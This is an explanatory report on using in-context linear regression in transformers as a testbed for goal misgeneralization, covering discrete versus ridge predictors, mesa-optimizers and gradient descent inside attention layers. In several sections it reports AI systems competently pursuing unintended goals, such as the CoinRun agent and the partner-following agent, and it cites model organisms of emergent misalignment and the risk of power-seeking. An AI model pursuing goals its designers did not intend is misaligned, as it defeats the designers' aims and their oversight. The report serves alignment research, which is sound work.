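# In-context regression as a testbed for goal misgeneralization

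## In-context regression and goal misgeneralization explained

In-context regression is an artificial prediction problem that researchers use to study how neural networks learn from examples in their input. The network receives a few pairs (x, y), all from one unknown function, and has to predict y for a new x without any change to its weights. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system, under conditions absent from training, keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a goal its designer never intended. Work on in-context regression comes mostly from machine learning theory, while goal misgeneralization is a topic in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue their designers' intended aims.

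### The regression task

The usual version of the problem is linear, and the setup of Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, has become a common reference point. A task in their sense is one weight vector w, a list of D numbers. To make a training sequence, the experimenter picks one w, draws K random vectors x from a standard normal distribution, and computes a target for each:

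y = w·x + noise

Here w·x is the sum of each entry of x times the matching entry of w. The noise is a random number with mean zero and variance σ². In most of their experiments D is 8, K is 16 and σ² is 0.25. A transformer takes the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on as input. This is the type of network behind today's language models, though this one has only eight layers.

The transformer predicts each y from the current x and the pairs that came before it. Each sequence therefore contains sixteen regression problems with the same w, the first with no earlier examples and the last with fifteen. Training minimizes the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over all the positions. The standard run takes 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total, each with new x's and noise.

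After training, the network's weights are frozen. These weights are separate from w, which is a property of the task and does not appear in the input. At test time the network may face a w that did not occur in training, and it can infer that w only from the examples, in a single pass. Language models do something similar when they continue the pattern of a few worked examples in a user's prompt.

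*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) treats this as meta-learning, or learning to learn. Ordinary regression fits one w to one dataset. Here each training example is a whole dataset, and training has to find a procedure that turns any such dataset into good predictions. So there are two layers of learning, a slow one that changes the network's weights and a fast one that happens inside the network while the weights stay fixed.

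It is harder to say what the fast layer consists of. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) investigates the hypothesis that the network encodes a small model in its activations and trains that model on the examples as it computes. Other researchers have worked out by hand which transformer weights would carry out gradient descent in this way, but Raventós and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that more experiments were needed to show that trained transformers match such constructions. The setting also doesn't require a transformer. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same regression tasks but replaces the network with kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs.

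### The best possible predictor

For tasks like these one can calculate how well any predictor could possibly do. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest expected error for a given task distribution, and under squared error it has a simple form. Write S for everything the network has to go on (the earlier pairs and the current x), a for its prediction, and m for the mean of y given S. Then

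E[(a − y)² | S] = (a − m)² + E[(m − y)² | S]

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2(a − m) · E[m − y | S], which is zero because m is the mean of y given S. The last term on the right does not contain a, so the choice of prediction cannot reduce it. The term (a − m)² is zero when a equals m and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore m, the average value of y given the examples, which statisticians call the posterior mean.

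The noise averages out to zero, so m equals ŵ·x, where ŵ is an average over all the weight vectors that could have produced the data. Each vector is weighted in proportion to how common it is in the task distribution and how well it fits the examples. The best predictor for linear regression therefore depends on the distribution of tasks.

Wakayama and Suzuki use the same algebra to split a model's error, measured against the true function without noise, into two parts. The Bayes gap is the distance between the model's predictions and the optimal ones. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the examples, and it is the same for every model. An experimenter who can compute both can tell whether the error is large because the model is poor or because no model could do well with so few examples.

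*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) compared a trained transformer's predictions with the optimal ones, given by exact Bayesian inference, in 2 to 32 dimensions. The transformer could approximate the optimal predictions under varied settings, though less easily as the number of dimensions or the number of components in the task distribution grew.

### Two task distributions and their optima

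Raventós and colleagues use two task distributions. The training task distribution is uniform over a finite list of M weight vectors. The intended task distribution covers all weight vectors, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each distribution has its own Bayes-optimal predictor.

For the finite list it is the discrete predictor, or dMMSE (for "discrete minimum mean squared error"). Take each listed vector wᵢ and add up its squared errors on the earlier examples, Eᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)². Then

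ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ / 2σ²)

The predictor averages the listed vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The exponential magnifies differences in fit, so after a few examples one vector usually has nearly all the weight. Before any examples, ŵ is the plain average of the list.

For the Gaussian distribution the optimum is the ridge predictor:

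ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the matrix whose rows are the earlier x's, y is the column of their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This ŵ minimizes the squared error on the examples plus a penalty of σ² times the squared length of w, and computing it doesn't require a list. With no examples, ŵ is zero. With few, the penalty keeps it close to zero. As examples accumulate, the penalty matters less and ŵ approaches the ordinary least squares estimate.

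A made-up example in one dimension shows how much the discrete and ridge predictors can differ. Suppose that the training list contains only w = 1 and w = −1, that σ² is 0.25, and that the true task, w = 0.5, is not on the list. The examples are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which happen to lie on the true line. The squared errors add up to 1.25 for w = 1 and 11.25 for w = −1, so the discrete predictor puts practically all its weight on w = 1. The ridge predictor estimates w as 2.5/5.25, or about 0.48. At x = 3, the discrete predictor gives 3 and the ridge predictor gives 1.43, while the true value is 1.5. More examples from the same line would bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5 but would further increase the discrete predictor's weight on w = 1.

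Raventós and colleagues point out that a transformer that fully minimized its training loss would behave like the discrete predictor, while one that did as well as possible on new tasks would behave like ridge regression. In their experiments, whether a trained transformer was closer to the discrete predictor or to ridge regression depended largely on how many tasks the list contained.

### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

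The vocabulary of goals comes from a different literature. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. For example, a bottle cap holds water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

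Training procedures such as gradient descent are optimizers in this sense, since they search through settings of a network's weights. The network they produce could sometimes be an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta", meaning one level below instead of one above). The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. Nobody writes it down, and it may differ from the objective the designer trained on.

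Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and what the designer actually wants. In a toy example from the same paper, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in training, so either could become the mesa-objective. The two objectives lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. A situation where an intended objective and a proxy for it differ in this way is called a distinguishing situation.

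In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained that watching the agent during training cannot show which of the two objectives it has, because both produce the same behaviour there. Which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process, its tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others that score equally well.

The 2019 paper's survey of related work identifies meta-learning as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The evidence was modest. Two groups had trained networks by reinforcement learning (training by reward for actions) and claimed that the networks then carried out a learning procedure of their own, without retraining for each new environment. In-context regression is also meta-learning, so it may also produce mesa-optimizers. But a network can learn from examples without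 searching for anything, and a good prediction rule alone does not make a mesa-optimizer.

### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

Goal misgeneralization describes an agent's behaviour and does not require any claim about internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say that it occurs when an agent out of distribution earns low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the reward the agent was trained on the intended objective, and the one it appears to optimize the behavioural objective. In their best-known example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

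In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops doing anything competently, so it isn't pursuing a second objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles as well as ever, but it followed the new partner and was penalised repeatedly. Its score fell well below zero, which is roughly what it would have earned by getting stuck. This difference is a large part of why alignment researchers worry more about competent failures.

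Goal misgeneralization is often confused with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the reward its designer wrote. Both can lead to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but a system that games its specification is doing what it was rewarded for. The sphere-visiting agent had a correct training signal. It earned reward only for visiting the spheres in the right order, and would have scored lower for its later behaviour if that behaviour had come up in training.

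Shah and colleagues also loosen the definition, so that it covers any kind of learning and requires no internal representation of a goal. They add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. One of their cases involves in-context learning and no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples in which it evaluated a sum by first asking the user for two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before the answer. They describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once, which shows how simple a "goal" can be under the looser definition.

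### Two uses of "model organism"

Biologists study mice and fruit flies because these animals are simpler and easier to handle than the ones they ultimately want to understand. In machine learning, a model organism is likewise a simple system built or chosen to show a phenomenon reliably, and how useful it is depends on which phenomenon it shows.

The regression transformer already serves as a model organism for in-context learning. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses linear regression as a "controlled and analytically tractable setting" for studying how transformers learn in context. The Kempner Institute's *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* notes that the conditions under which large models learn in context are not fully understood, and studies regression in a simplified transformer to identify some of them. In this role, the transformer only needs to show an ability,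 without anything going wrong.

A model organism of misalignment has to be misaligned. AXRP's episode *39* (2024) describes a line of research that creates AI models with various types of misalignment to understand how the misalignment arises and whether it can be removed. Hubinger, who worked on it at the AI company Anthropic, compares it in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* to mouse studies, in which researchers produce a disease in the laboratory to study it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues take this approach in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using language models that become broadly misaligned after further training on narrowly harmful data. On this analogy, a transformer that does regression well is a healthy mouse, and its usefulness for studying in-context learning is little evidence of whether it can become misaligned.

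### The question

The case for using in-context regression as a model organism of goal misgeneralization, in the sense that involves misalignment, is that the best predictors for the training tasks and for the intended tasks are both known formulas. An experimenter can therefore check whether a model that fails on new tasks is competently following the wrong formula. This argument is reconstructed from several papers and is not the thesis of any one of them. One objection is that a regression learner only outputs numbers, so calling its prediction rule a goal just gives an ordinary generalization error a grander name. Another view is that reinforcement learning is a better testbed because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, researchers can separate an agent's grasp of its environment from the reward it pursues, which is hard to do in supervised learning.

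## The case for tasks whose best solution can be calculated

In regression, the experimenter defines both the training task distribution and the intended one before training begins. Language models have no comparable description of everything they should be able to do. Raventós and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant, whose intended task distribution might be the set of all instructions we want it to follow. Nobody can write down that set, and the text used to train language models is too large and complex to sort neatly into tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that the regression setup lets the experimenter control the diversity of the training tasks directly, by changing the number of weight vectors used in training, and calculate the best predictor for both the training tasks and the intended ones.

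Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, make a similar case for what they call Bayesian wind tunnels. These are artificial problems with an exactly known correct posterior at every step and too many possible tasks for a network to memorize. One of them is regression, with three-dimensional weight vectors, a noise variance of 0.25 and six example pairs before the prediction. They point out that natural language offers no correct posterior to check a model against, so it is hard to tell real inference from pattern matching. A test for goal misgeneralization also benefits from a known answer, though it needs a short list of training tasks so that a network can specialize in them.

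Neither group was writing about goal misgeneralization. Raventós and colleagues touch on alignment in their opening paragraph, where they call in-context learning potentially harmful because the learning algorithm emerges during training and nobody designs it. They cite Hubinger and colleagues' paper on mesa-optimizers. Treating the best predictor for the training tasks as an unintended objective that a model might competently follow is this report's interpretation.

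### Two training tasks and a new one

The earlier one-dimensional example, with training tasks w = 1 and w = −1 and a noise variance of 0.25, is worth taking further. The two training tasks are equally common, and the intended tasks come from a standard normal distribution. With only two tasks on the list, the formula for the discrete predictor shrinks to

ŵ = tanh(Σxy / 0.25)

Here Σxy is the sum of x times y over the examples, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat beyond −3 and 3. The ridge predictor becomes

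ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

Suppose that a model sees eight examples, all at x = 1. Both estimates then depend only on the mean of the eight y's.

| Mean y | Discrete estimate | Ridge estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| −0.3 | −1.00 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The training task w = 1 gives a mean of 1 on average. The two estimates are almost equal there, so a model's prediction after eight such examples is weak evidence of which rule it follows. Training still slightly favours the discrete predictor. Averaged over the noise, the ridge predictor has a squared error of about 0.03 at x = 1 beyond the unavoidable 0.25, while the discrete predictor has almost none. The difference is larger with fewer examples. After a single example with y = 1, the discrete estimate is 1.00 and the ridge estimate is 0.80.

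Now take a new task, w = 0.3, and suppose the mean of the eight y's is exactly 0.3. The ridge estimate is 0.29, which is nearly right. The discrete estimate is 1.00, with odds of about 200 million to one for w = 1 over w = −1. Those odds would be correct if 1 and −1 were the only possible tasks. But a mean of 0.3 is about four standard errors below the mean expected under w = 1, and more than seven above the mean expected under w = −1. The discrete predictor only compares the listed tasks with each other, so the fact that both fit badly doesn't affect its estimate.

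The discrete predictor still looks competent when it fails. Its answers on the new task all lie on the line y = x, and it still responds to the examples, since a mean of −0.3 would flip its estimate of w to −1. It can still work out the sign of w from noisy data, which is the skill that training called for. The training signal was also correct, because every target came from the task that the model was supposed to infer. The example therefore fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, if a prediction rule can count as a goal.

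More evidence makes the discrete predictor worse. Its estimate is 0.83 after one example with y = 0.3 at x = 1, and 1.00 after eight such examples, so its error grows from 0.53 to 0.70. The ridge predictor's error falls from 0.06 to 0.01. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar effect in an agent that plans with separate learned models of its environment and its reward. If the reward model is biased, a better environment model can make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This is a practical reason to separate the two kinds of failure, because a change that usually improves generalization may not help with a misgeneralized goal, or may make it worse.

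### Reading a model's rule from its predictions

Nobody knows in advance which rule a trained network will follow, and its error on new tasks is not enough to identify the rule. For example, two networks might receive the eight examples from w = 0.3 and predict y at x = 1, with network A predicting 1.00 and network B predicting −0.4. The true value is 0.3, so both have a squared error of 0.49. But network A agrees with the discrete predictor, while network B is 1.40 away from it and 0.69 away from the ridge predictor. A single prediction proves little, but if the same pattern held over thousands of inputs, network A would be competently following the wrong rule, while network B would be following neither rule and might have broken down.

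Raventós and colleagues make this comparison over many inputs. They give the network and a reference predictor the same sequences, square the difference between their predictions at each position, average the results, and divide by the number of dimensions. They do this for both the discrete and ridge predictors, on sequences from the training tasks and from the intended tasks, which gives four distances for each network.

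Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine the distances to the two predictors into one number. With d for distance,

r = [d(network, ridge) − d(network, discrete)] / d(ridge, discrete)

relative distance = (r + 1) / 2

The result is 0 for a network that matches the ridge predictor and 1 for a network that matches the discrete predictor. In the example with w = 0.3, a prediction of 0.95 scores 0.93 and a prediction of 0.35 scores 0.08. Wurgaft and colleagues use the same measure in two other settings, estimating the mix of balls in an urn and classifying items into two groups. Each setting has its own two predictors, one that assumes the training tasks and one that assumes the wider distribution.

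The relative distance can mislead on its own. Network B, which predicts −0.4, is far from both predictors, yet it scores exactly 0, the same as a perfect ridge predictor, because the formula measures only the difference between the two distances. Any claim that a network follows a particular rule also needs the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues report as well.

A score near the middle is also ambiguous, because it could come from a blend of the discrete and ridge predictors or from some third rule. Raventós and colleagues tested one such rule, a smoothed version of the discrete predictor that replaces each listed weight vector with a small Gaussian cloud, since a network might remember the vectors only roughly. If the clouds around 1 and −1 have a standard deviation of 0.2, the smoothed predictor gives an estimate of 0.61 in the example, for a relative distance of 0.45. An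 experimenter with only the discrete and ridge predictors as references might call that a blend, but would see an exact match after calculating the smoothed predictor as well.

*Universal priors* (2026) uses several references in this way on a related estimation problem, empirical Bayes. At the length it was trained on, the transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator in cases where that estimator was easy to compute. At other lengths, its outputs matched an α-posterior, which counts each observation as only a fraction α of one. The fraction was roughly the training length divided by the test length, so a transformer trained on 100 observations and tested on 200 would count each one as about half an observation. Without the α-posterior as a reference, the experiment would have shown only that the outputs departed from the optimum at new lengths, not which rule fitted the departure.

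The discrete predictor is also a useful baseline for simpler networks. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) defines a measure of whether a predictor adapts to a new regression task or relies on memorized ones, and uses it to compare a simplified transformer with the discrete predictor as the number of training tasks grows. When the inputs x change but the tasks don't, Wakayama and Suzuki find that all the added error is in the Bayes gap, the part of the error that comes from the model.

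Without a calculated solution to compare against, researchers have to infer much more from behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level", which is an interpretation of what the agent did when the coin was elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that researchers in such cases can observe only behaviour, so they cannot know what goal the system has learned, if any. It adds that a misgeneralized goal is often hard to tell from a misgeneralized capability. Researchers have to think of possible goals, build situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour, and judge whether the agent is still acting competently.

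In regression, researchers can do much of that judging by measuring distances. They still have to think of the candidate rules, and a network that follows a rule nobody thought of will look like network B. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to the predictions of many networks at many points in training. They didn't supply the formula for either predictor, but the second of these directions correlated with the difference between the discrete and ridge predictors.

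### Changing one cause at a time

Suppose the experimenter adds a third task, w = 0.3, to the training list. After eight examples with mean 0.3, the discrete estimate drops from 1.00 to 0.30. The experimenter can calculate this before training any network, and knows that nothing else in the data-generating process has changed. This control helps in studying goal misgeneralization, where several rules may do about equally well in training and the experimenter wants to know what leads a network to learn one of them. It is harder to get with natural data, where changing one feature usually changes others.

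Carroll and colleagues built their task lists so that each longer list contains all the shorter ones, which means that adding tasks never changes the old ones. One task is on every list, so they could compare all the networks on the same inputs. Their lists run from a single task to 32,768, and they also trained a network on an unlimited supply of tasks. Raventós and colleagues controlled for more in one experiment with small transformers. For each list length, they trained four networks with the same initial weights, the same x's and the same noise, so that the networks differed only in which randomly drawn weight vectors were on the list. In other experiments, they varied the amount of data, the depth and width of the network, and weight decay (a penalty on large network weights).

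Such comparisons require many training runs, so it helps that each run takes little compute. A run by Raventós and colleagues took about four hours on a TPU v2-8, a unit with eight of Google's AI processor cores. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and 2.65 million parameters. At this scale, an experimenter can repeat a result with new random seeds, which is important when the rule a network learns may depend partly on chance.

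Some alignment researchers have argued on forums for working at this scale, though with other tasks in mind. *Omniscaling to MNIST* proposes a rule of thumb that a method meant for powerful future systems should also work on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The post includes code that trains 256 digit classifiers in 15 seconds on a single GPU. It also describes how small experiments helped three safety projects. In one, researchers had found that a language model could pick up a preference for a certain animal by training on number sequences that another model had generated. They then reproduced the effect in digit classifiers, which suggested that it was a general property of neural networks, not just of language models.

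The post concedes that the rule of thumb is false as a general claim, because some important properties appear only in large models. A commenter objected that MNIST is so easy that networks trained on it often do nothing interesting, and that researchers who rely on it will throw away good ideas. This objection is somewhat weaker for regression. Its inputs are at least as simple as MNIST's, but the network has to infer a new function from every sequence, and the discrete and ridge predictors do this in substantially different ways.

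Hand-made mathematical functions also provide as much data as anyone wants, suit networks of many sizes, and let a researcher adjust one property at a time. When a language model behaves deceptively in an experiment, it can be hard to know how much depends on words such as "goal" or "lie" in its prompts and training text. A purely numerical task avoids this problem. *PolyGround*, which uses polynomial regression as a testbed for studying the alignment of language models, comes closest to stating the case for regression explicitly. It promises faster iteration, less computing power and a better understanding of what models do.

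*Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues that researchers can demonstrate each component of a failure separately and with varying degrees of realism, so regression does not have to reproduce misalignment as a whole. It could isolate one component, the choice between two rules that training barely distinguishes.

### The ideal predictor and the network

Advocates of regression must concede that the formulas describe the ideal predictor, not what happens inside a network. Agarwal and colleagues say this about their own theorem. It identifies the function with the lowest expected loss, whatever the architecture, but does not show that a given network can represent that function or will learn it. When a network does match the function, their claim is only about how its outputs depend on its inputs.

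In the example with two tasks, two networks could make identical predictions on every input but compute them differently. One might store the values 1 and −1, score each against the examples, and average them, weighted by score. The other might add up x times y across the examples, divide by 0.25 and apply tanh. Both would be at distance zero from the discrete predictor, but only the first would represent the two tasks separately and compare them.

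*Omniscaling to MNIST* reports an experiment in which this problem occurred. Further training made a digit classifier's outputs on all ten digits nearly match those of a network that had never learned the digits 2 to 9. Yet the classifier relearned those digits much more easily than the other network learned them, so it must have kept information that its outputs didn't reveal.

The forum post *transparency for generalizing alignment from toy models* argues for toy models by comparing them to a sorting program, which programmers can study on short lists until they understand why it will also work on long ones. It applies the same idea to inner alignment, provided researchers can see and understand the system's inner workings. In regression, researchers understand the discrete and ridge predictors this way because they have the formulas. But a trained transformer that matches one of these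 predictors is still a set of learned weights, and researchers would have to find the search and the objective inside it to claim that it is a mesa-optimizer.

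## The doubt that a regression learner has a goal

Transformers trained on linear regression may learn to run gradient descent on the examples in their input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) presented evidence for this and described the trained networks as mesa-optimizers. If that description is right, some regression learners have an internal objective, which makes it harder to deny that they have anything that could count as a goal. Some alignment researchers who discussed the paper online saw strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist, while others thought the networks were just applying a fixed formula.

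### A gradient step inside one layer

The result starts from a simplified attention layer. Attention moves information between positions in a transformer's input. Each position produces a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the query at the current position with the keys at the others, then adds up the values, giving more weight to values whose keys better match the query. Standard transformers pass the match scores through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues leave softmax out, so their layer only multiplies and adds.

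Gradient descent on a regression problem needs much the same arithmetic. Start with a weight vector w of zero and measure its fit to N examples by

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient at w = 0 is −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step against the gradient, with learning rate η, gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input is

w₁·x_query = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

A linear attention layer computes exactly this sum if its keys are the xᵢ, its query is x_query, and its values are the yᵢ multiplied by η/N. The layer computes the prediction directly, without storing w₁.

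One gradient step rarely reaches the least-squares answer. In the one-dimensional example with eight observations at x = 1 and a mean y of 0.3, a step with η = 1 does reach it, giving w₁ = 0.3. If the eight observations were at x = 2 with a mean y of 0.6, the least-squares answer would still be 0.3, but a step with η = 1 would give 1.2. The right learning rate depends on the inputs, and training can tune it to the inputs that the network usually receives.

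### What trained transformers learned

The construction shows that a transformer could do this. To find out whether one learns to do it in training, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free tasks with ten dimensions and ten examples each. They then built a second layer by hand from the formula, choosing its learning rate by a search over 10,000 tasks. The two layers had the same loss, and the weight vectors implied by their predictions pointed in almost exactly the same direction. After correcting for a difference in scale, they could average the trained and hand-built weights without changing the loss. The averaging test is the most convincing because it compares the weights, not just the predictions.

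A sceptic can answer that a gradient step is one of the few useful things a single linear attention layer can express on this task, so it would be surprising if training had produced something very different.

The match is looser in networks that resemble the ones people use. Transformers with two or five linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The researchers could match them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up the descent. For the five-layer network, they had to tune ten parameters, and averaging the weights now raised the loss. Transformers with softmax attention matched the construction less closely than those with linear attention.

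A follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), moved from regression pairs to next-token prediction, which is how language models learn. In the simplest case, a fixed matrix generated each sequence by turning one state into the next. To predict the next state, the network has to estimate the matrix from the states so far. Single linear layers again learned one gradient step almost exactly.

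For a six-layer linear network, the researchers found a compact expression that needed only 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200, but it was hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they turned to indirect evidence. They trained linear probes, which are simple regressions that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the next state more accurately from deeper layers, as one would expect if each layer improved an internal fit. In standard transformers with softmax, the error fell with sequence length nearly as it did for a hand-designed optimizer with one step per layer. These results are compatible with gradient descent in deeper networks, but another method that refines an estimate layer by layer might also produce them.

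In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer linear model trained on sequences of the form xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, using idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that, under a certain condition on the data distribution, training produces a network that estimates W by one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. The proof strengthens the evidence for the single-layer finding, but only for data that meet the condition.

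There are also regression learners that seem to do something other than gradient descent. For a straight line with one input, the least-squares prediction has a closed form:

ȳ + (C/V)(x_query − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means of the examples, C is the covariance of x and y, and V is the variance of x. Linear attention can't divide by V, but layer normalization, a standard transformer component, can, because it divides a vector's entries by their standard deviation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, hand-built a two-layer transformer that works this way, then trained ten networks of the same shape with the least-squares prediction itself as the target.

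In two of the ten runs, the trained network's division closely tracked division by V, with a correlation above 0.9. In the other eight, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.73. The network that predicted best had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used another method. Hagiwara notes that two layers may be too few for a fair comparison with gradient descent. Still, the runs suggest that small networks with the same design can make similarly accurate predictions using different methods. A closed-form calculation directly computes the answer that gradient descent approaches in steps, so it's hard to call it a search.

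None of these experiments shows a wrong objective. In the original regression experiments, each training sequence came with a new task drawn from a normal distribution, so a network that fits its examples by least squares is doing what its designers wanted. The example with two training tasks shows how a wrong rule could also use a gradient step. Its discrete estimate is tanh(Σxy / 0.25). A gradient step from zero computes Σxy up to a constant, and the tanh then pushes the result towards 1 or −1. An experimenter who found a gradient step inside a network would still need to know what the rest of the network does with the result.

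### An objective built into the arithmetic

Critics of the mesa-optimizer reading say that the attention layer lacks the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. They distinguish a program that can compute the gradient of any function it receives from one like the attention layer, which computes a single fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of squared error. No part of the layer represents squared error, so a researcher has no component to replace with a different measure of fit.

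Absolute error makes the point concrete. If fit is measured by (1/N) Σᵢ |w·xᵢ − yᵢ|, the first step from zero gives the prediction

(η/N) Σᵢ sign(yᵢ)(xᵢ·x_query)

where sign(y) is 1 for positive y and −1 for negative y. Suppose that two examples at x = 1 have targets of 3 and −0.1. With η = 1, the step for squared error gives a weight of 1.45. The step for absolute error gives a weight of 0, because the signs cancel. To redirect the layer from squared to absolute error, someone would have to replace every yᵢ with sign(yᵢ), and a linear layer can't compute a sign. The result would be a different circuit.

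The critics add that the word "optimizer" means very little without some requirement like this, because for any program one can invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does, and then say that the program maximizes that function. They are willing to say that the layer performs gradient descent on squared error, as long as the phrase means one fixed operation rather than a general method with squared error plugged in.

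One reply is that an optimizer should be redirectable, but it is unclear how redirectable it must be. A circuit might run gradient descent on the absolute, squared or largest error, depending on the prompt. Or it might switch between them only when a researcher changes a single internal parameter. If the researcher has to change too much, the result is a new circuit. Like many other terms in alignment research, "optimizer" may have no sharp cutoff.

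Regression would be a convenient place to try this. The least-squares fit makes the examples most likely when noise is Gaussian, but the fit with the least total absolute error does when noise follows a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values. Training a network on both kinds of noise, with a label in the input identifying the kind, would therefore favor switching between the two fits. But a network could pass the test by using two separate fixed formulas, so researchers would still have to look inside it for a shared search procedure.

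A network may more easily fit the wrong data than learn the wrong form of objective. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on dynamical systems, then gave them ordinary regression problems as alternating x's and y's. The networks' first layer had learned to pair each item with the one before it, which is right for a dynamical system. In regression, this also links each y to the next, unrelated x, so ten examples produce ten correct pairs and nine spurious ones. The networks still improved with more examples, but they predicted less accurately than a proper regression, and a least-squares fit to the overlapping pairs had a similar error curve. This is closer to a misgeneralized objective than anything in the single-layer results, since the networks kept fitting competently but fitted partly wrong data, though the case is mild because their errors still fell.

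### Predictions without consequences

Even if the network does optimize something, it may not pose the dangers that alignment researchers associate with optimizers, such as seeking power because it helps with almost any aim. Many of these dangers depend on what the objective measures. They arise when a system predicts how its outputs would affect the world and scores them by those effects. Squared error on a handful of examples doesn't depend on such effects, and critics argue that most functions are safe to optimize. For example, a system that minimizes (x² − 2)² just finds a square root of 2.

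In the regression setup, no prediction can affect a later input, because the x's are random and the y's come from the true task whatever the network predicts. Langosco and colleagues mention that a prediction system might pursue even the correct objective by undesirable means, such as self-fulfilling prophecies, but a regression learner has no way to make its predictions come true. They also warn that an agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states of its environment, but this learner can't change its environment at all.

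The reply is that ordinary gradient descent has no aims about the outside world either. It lowers a training loss without modelling how the trained network will affect anyone, yet Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer. A definition that required such aims would exclude the procedure that trains the networks. Critics responded that Hubinger and colleagues' definition isn't useful, because it doesn't pick out the systems worth worrying about. They also thought that a training loop with no link to real-world consequences was unlikely to be dangerous on its own.

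This leaves less disagreement than first appears. Some people had doubted that training would ever favour an internal optimizer, because it might be inefficient for a network to learn one. The single-layer results count against that doubt, but they are not evidence that training favours objectives about the world over objectives about fitting data. A regression learner might therefore help explain how training selects one rule over another, but it can't show what a system would do to protect a goal from its designers.

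### Learning or conditioning on observations

Another doubt came up before the regression results, in a discussion of the reinforcement-learning work that Hubinger and colleagues had cited as closest to mesa-optimization. The agents in that work faced tasks such as bandit problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and they improved with practice on each new problem.

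A critic found this unsurprising. The best strategy for a bandit problem has to use past payoffs in later choices, and training that works should produce something close to that strategy. The improvement therefore didn't show whether the agent searched for anything, since it might simply condition its choices on what it had observed. The critic accepted that one could also call this learning, but objected to treating it as new evidence of mesa-optimization.

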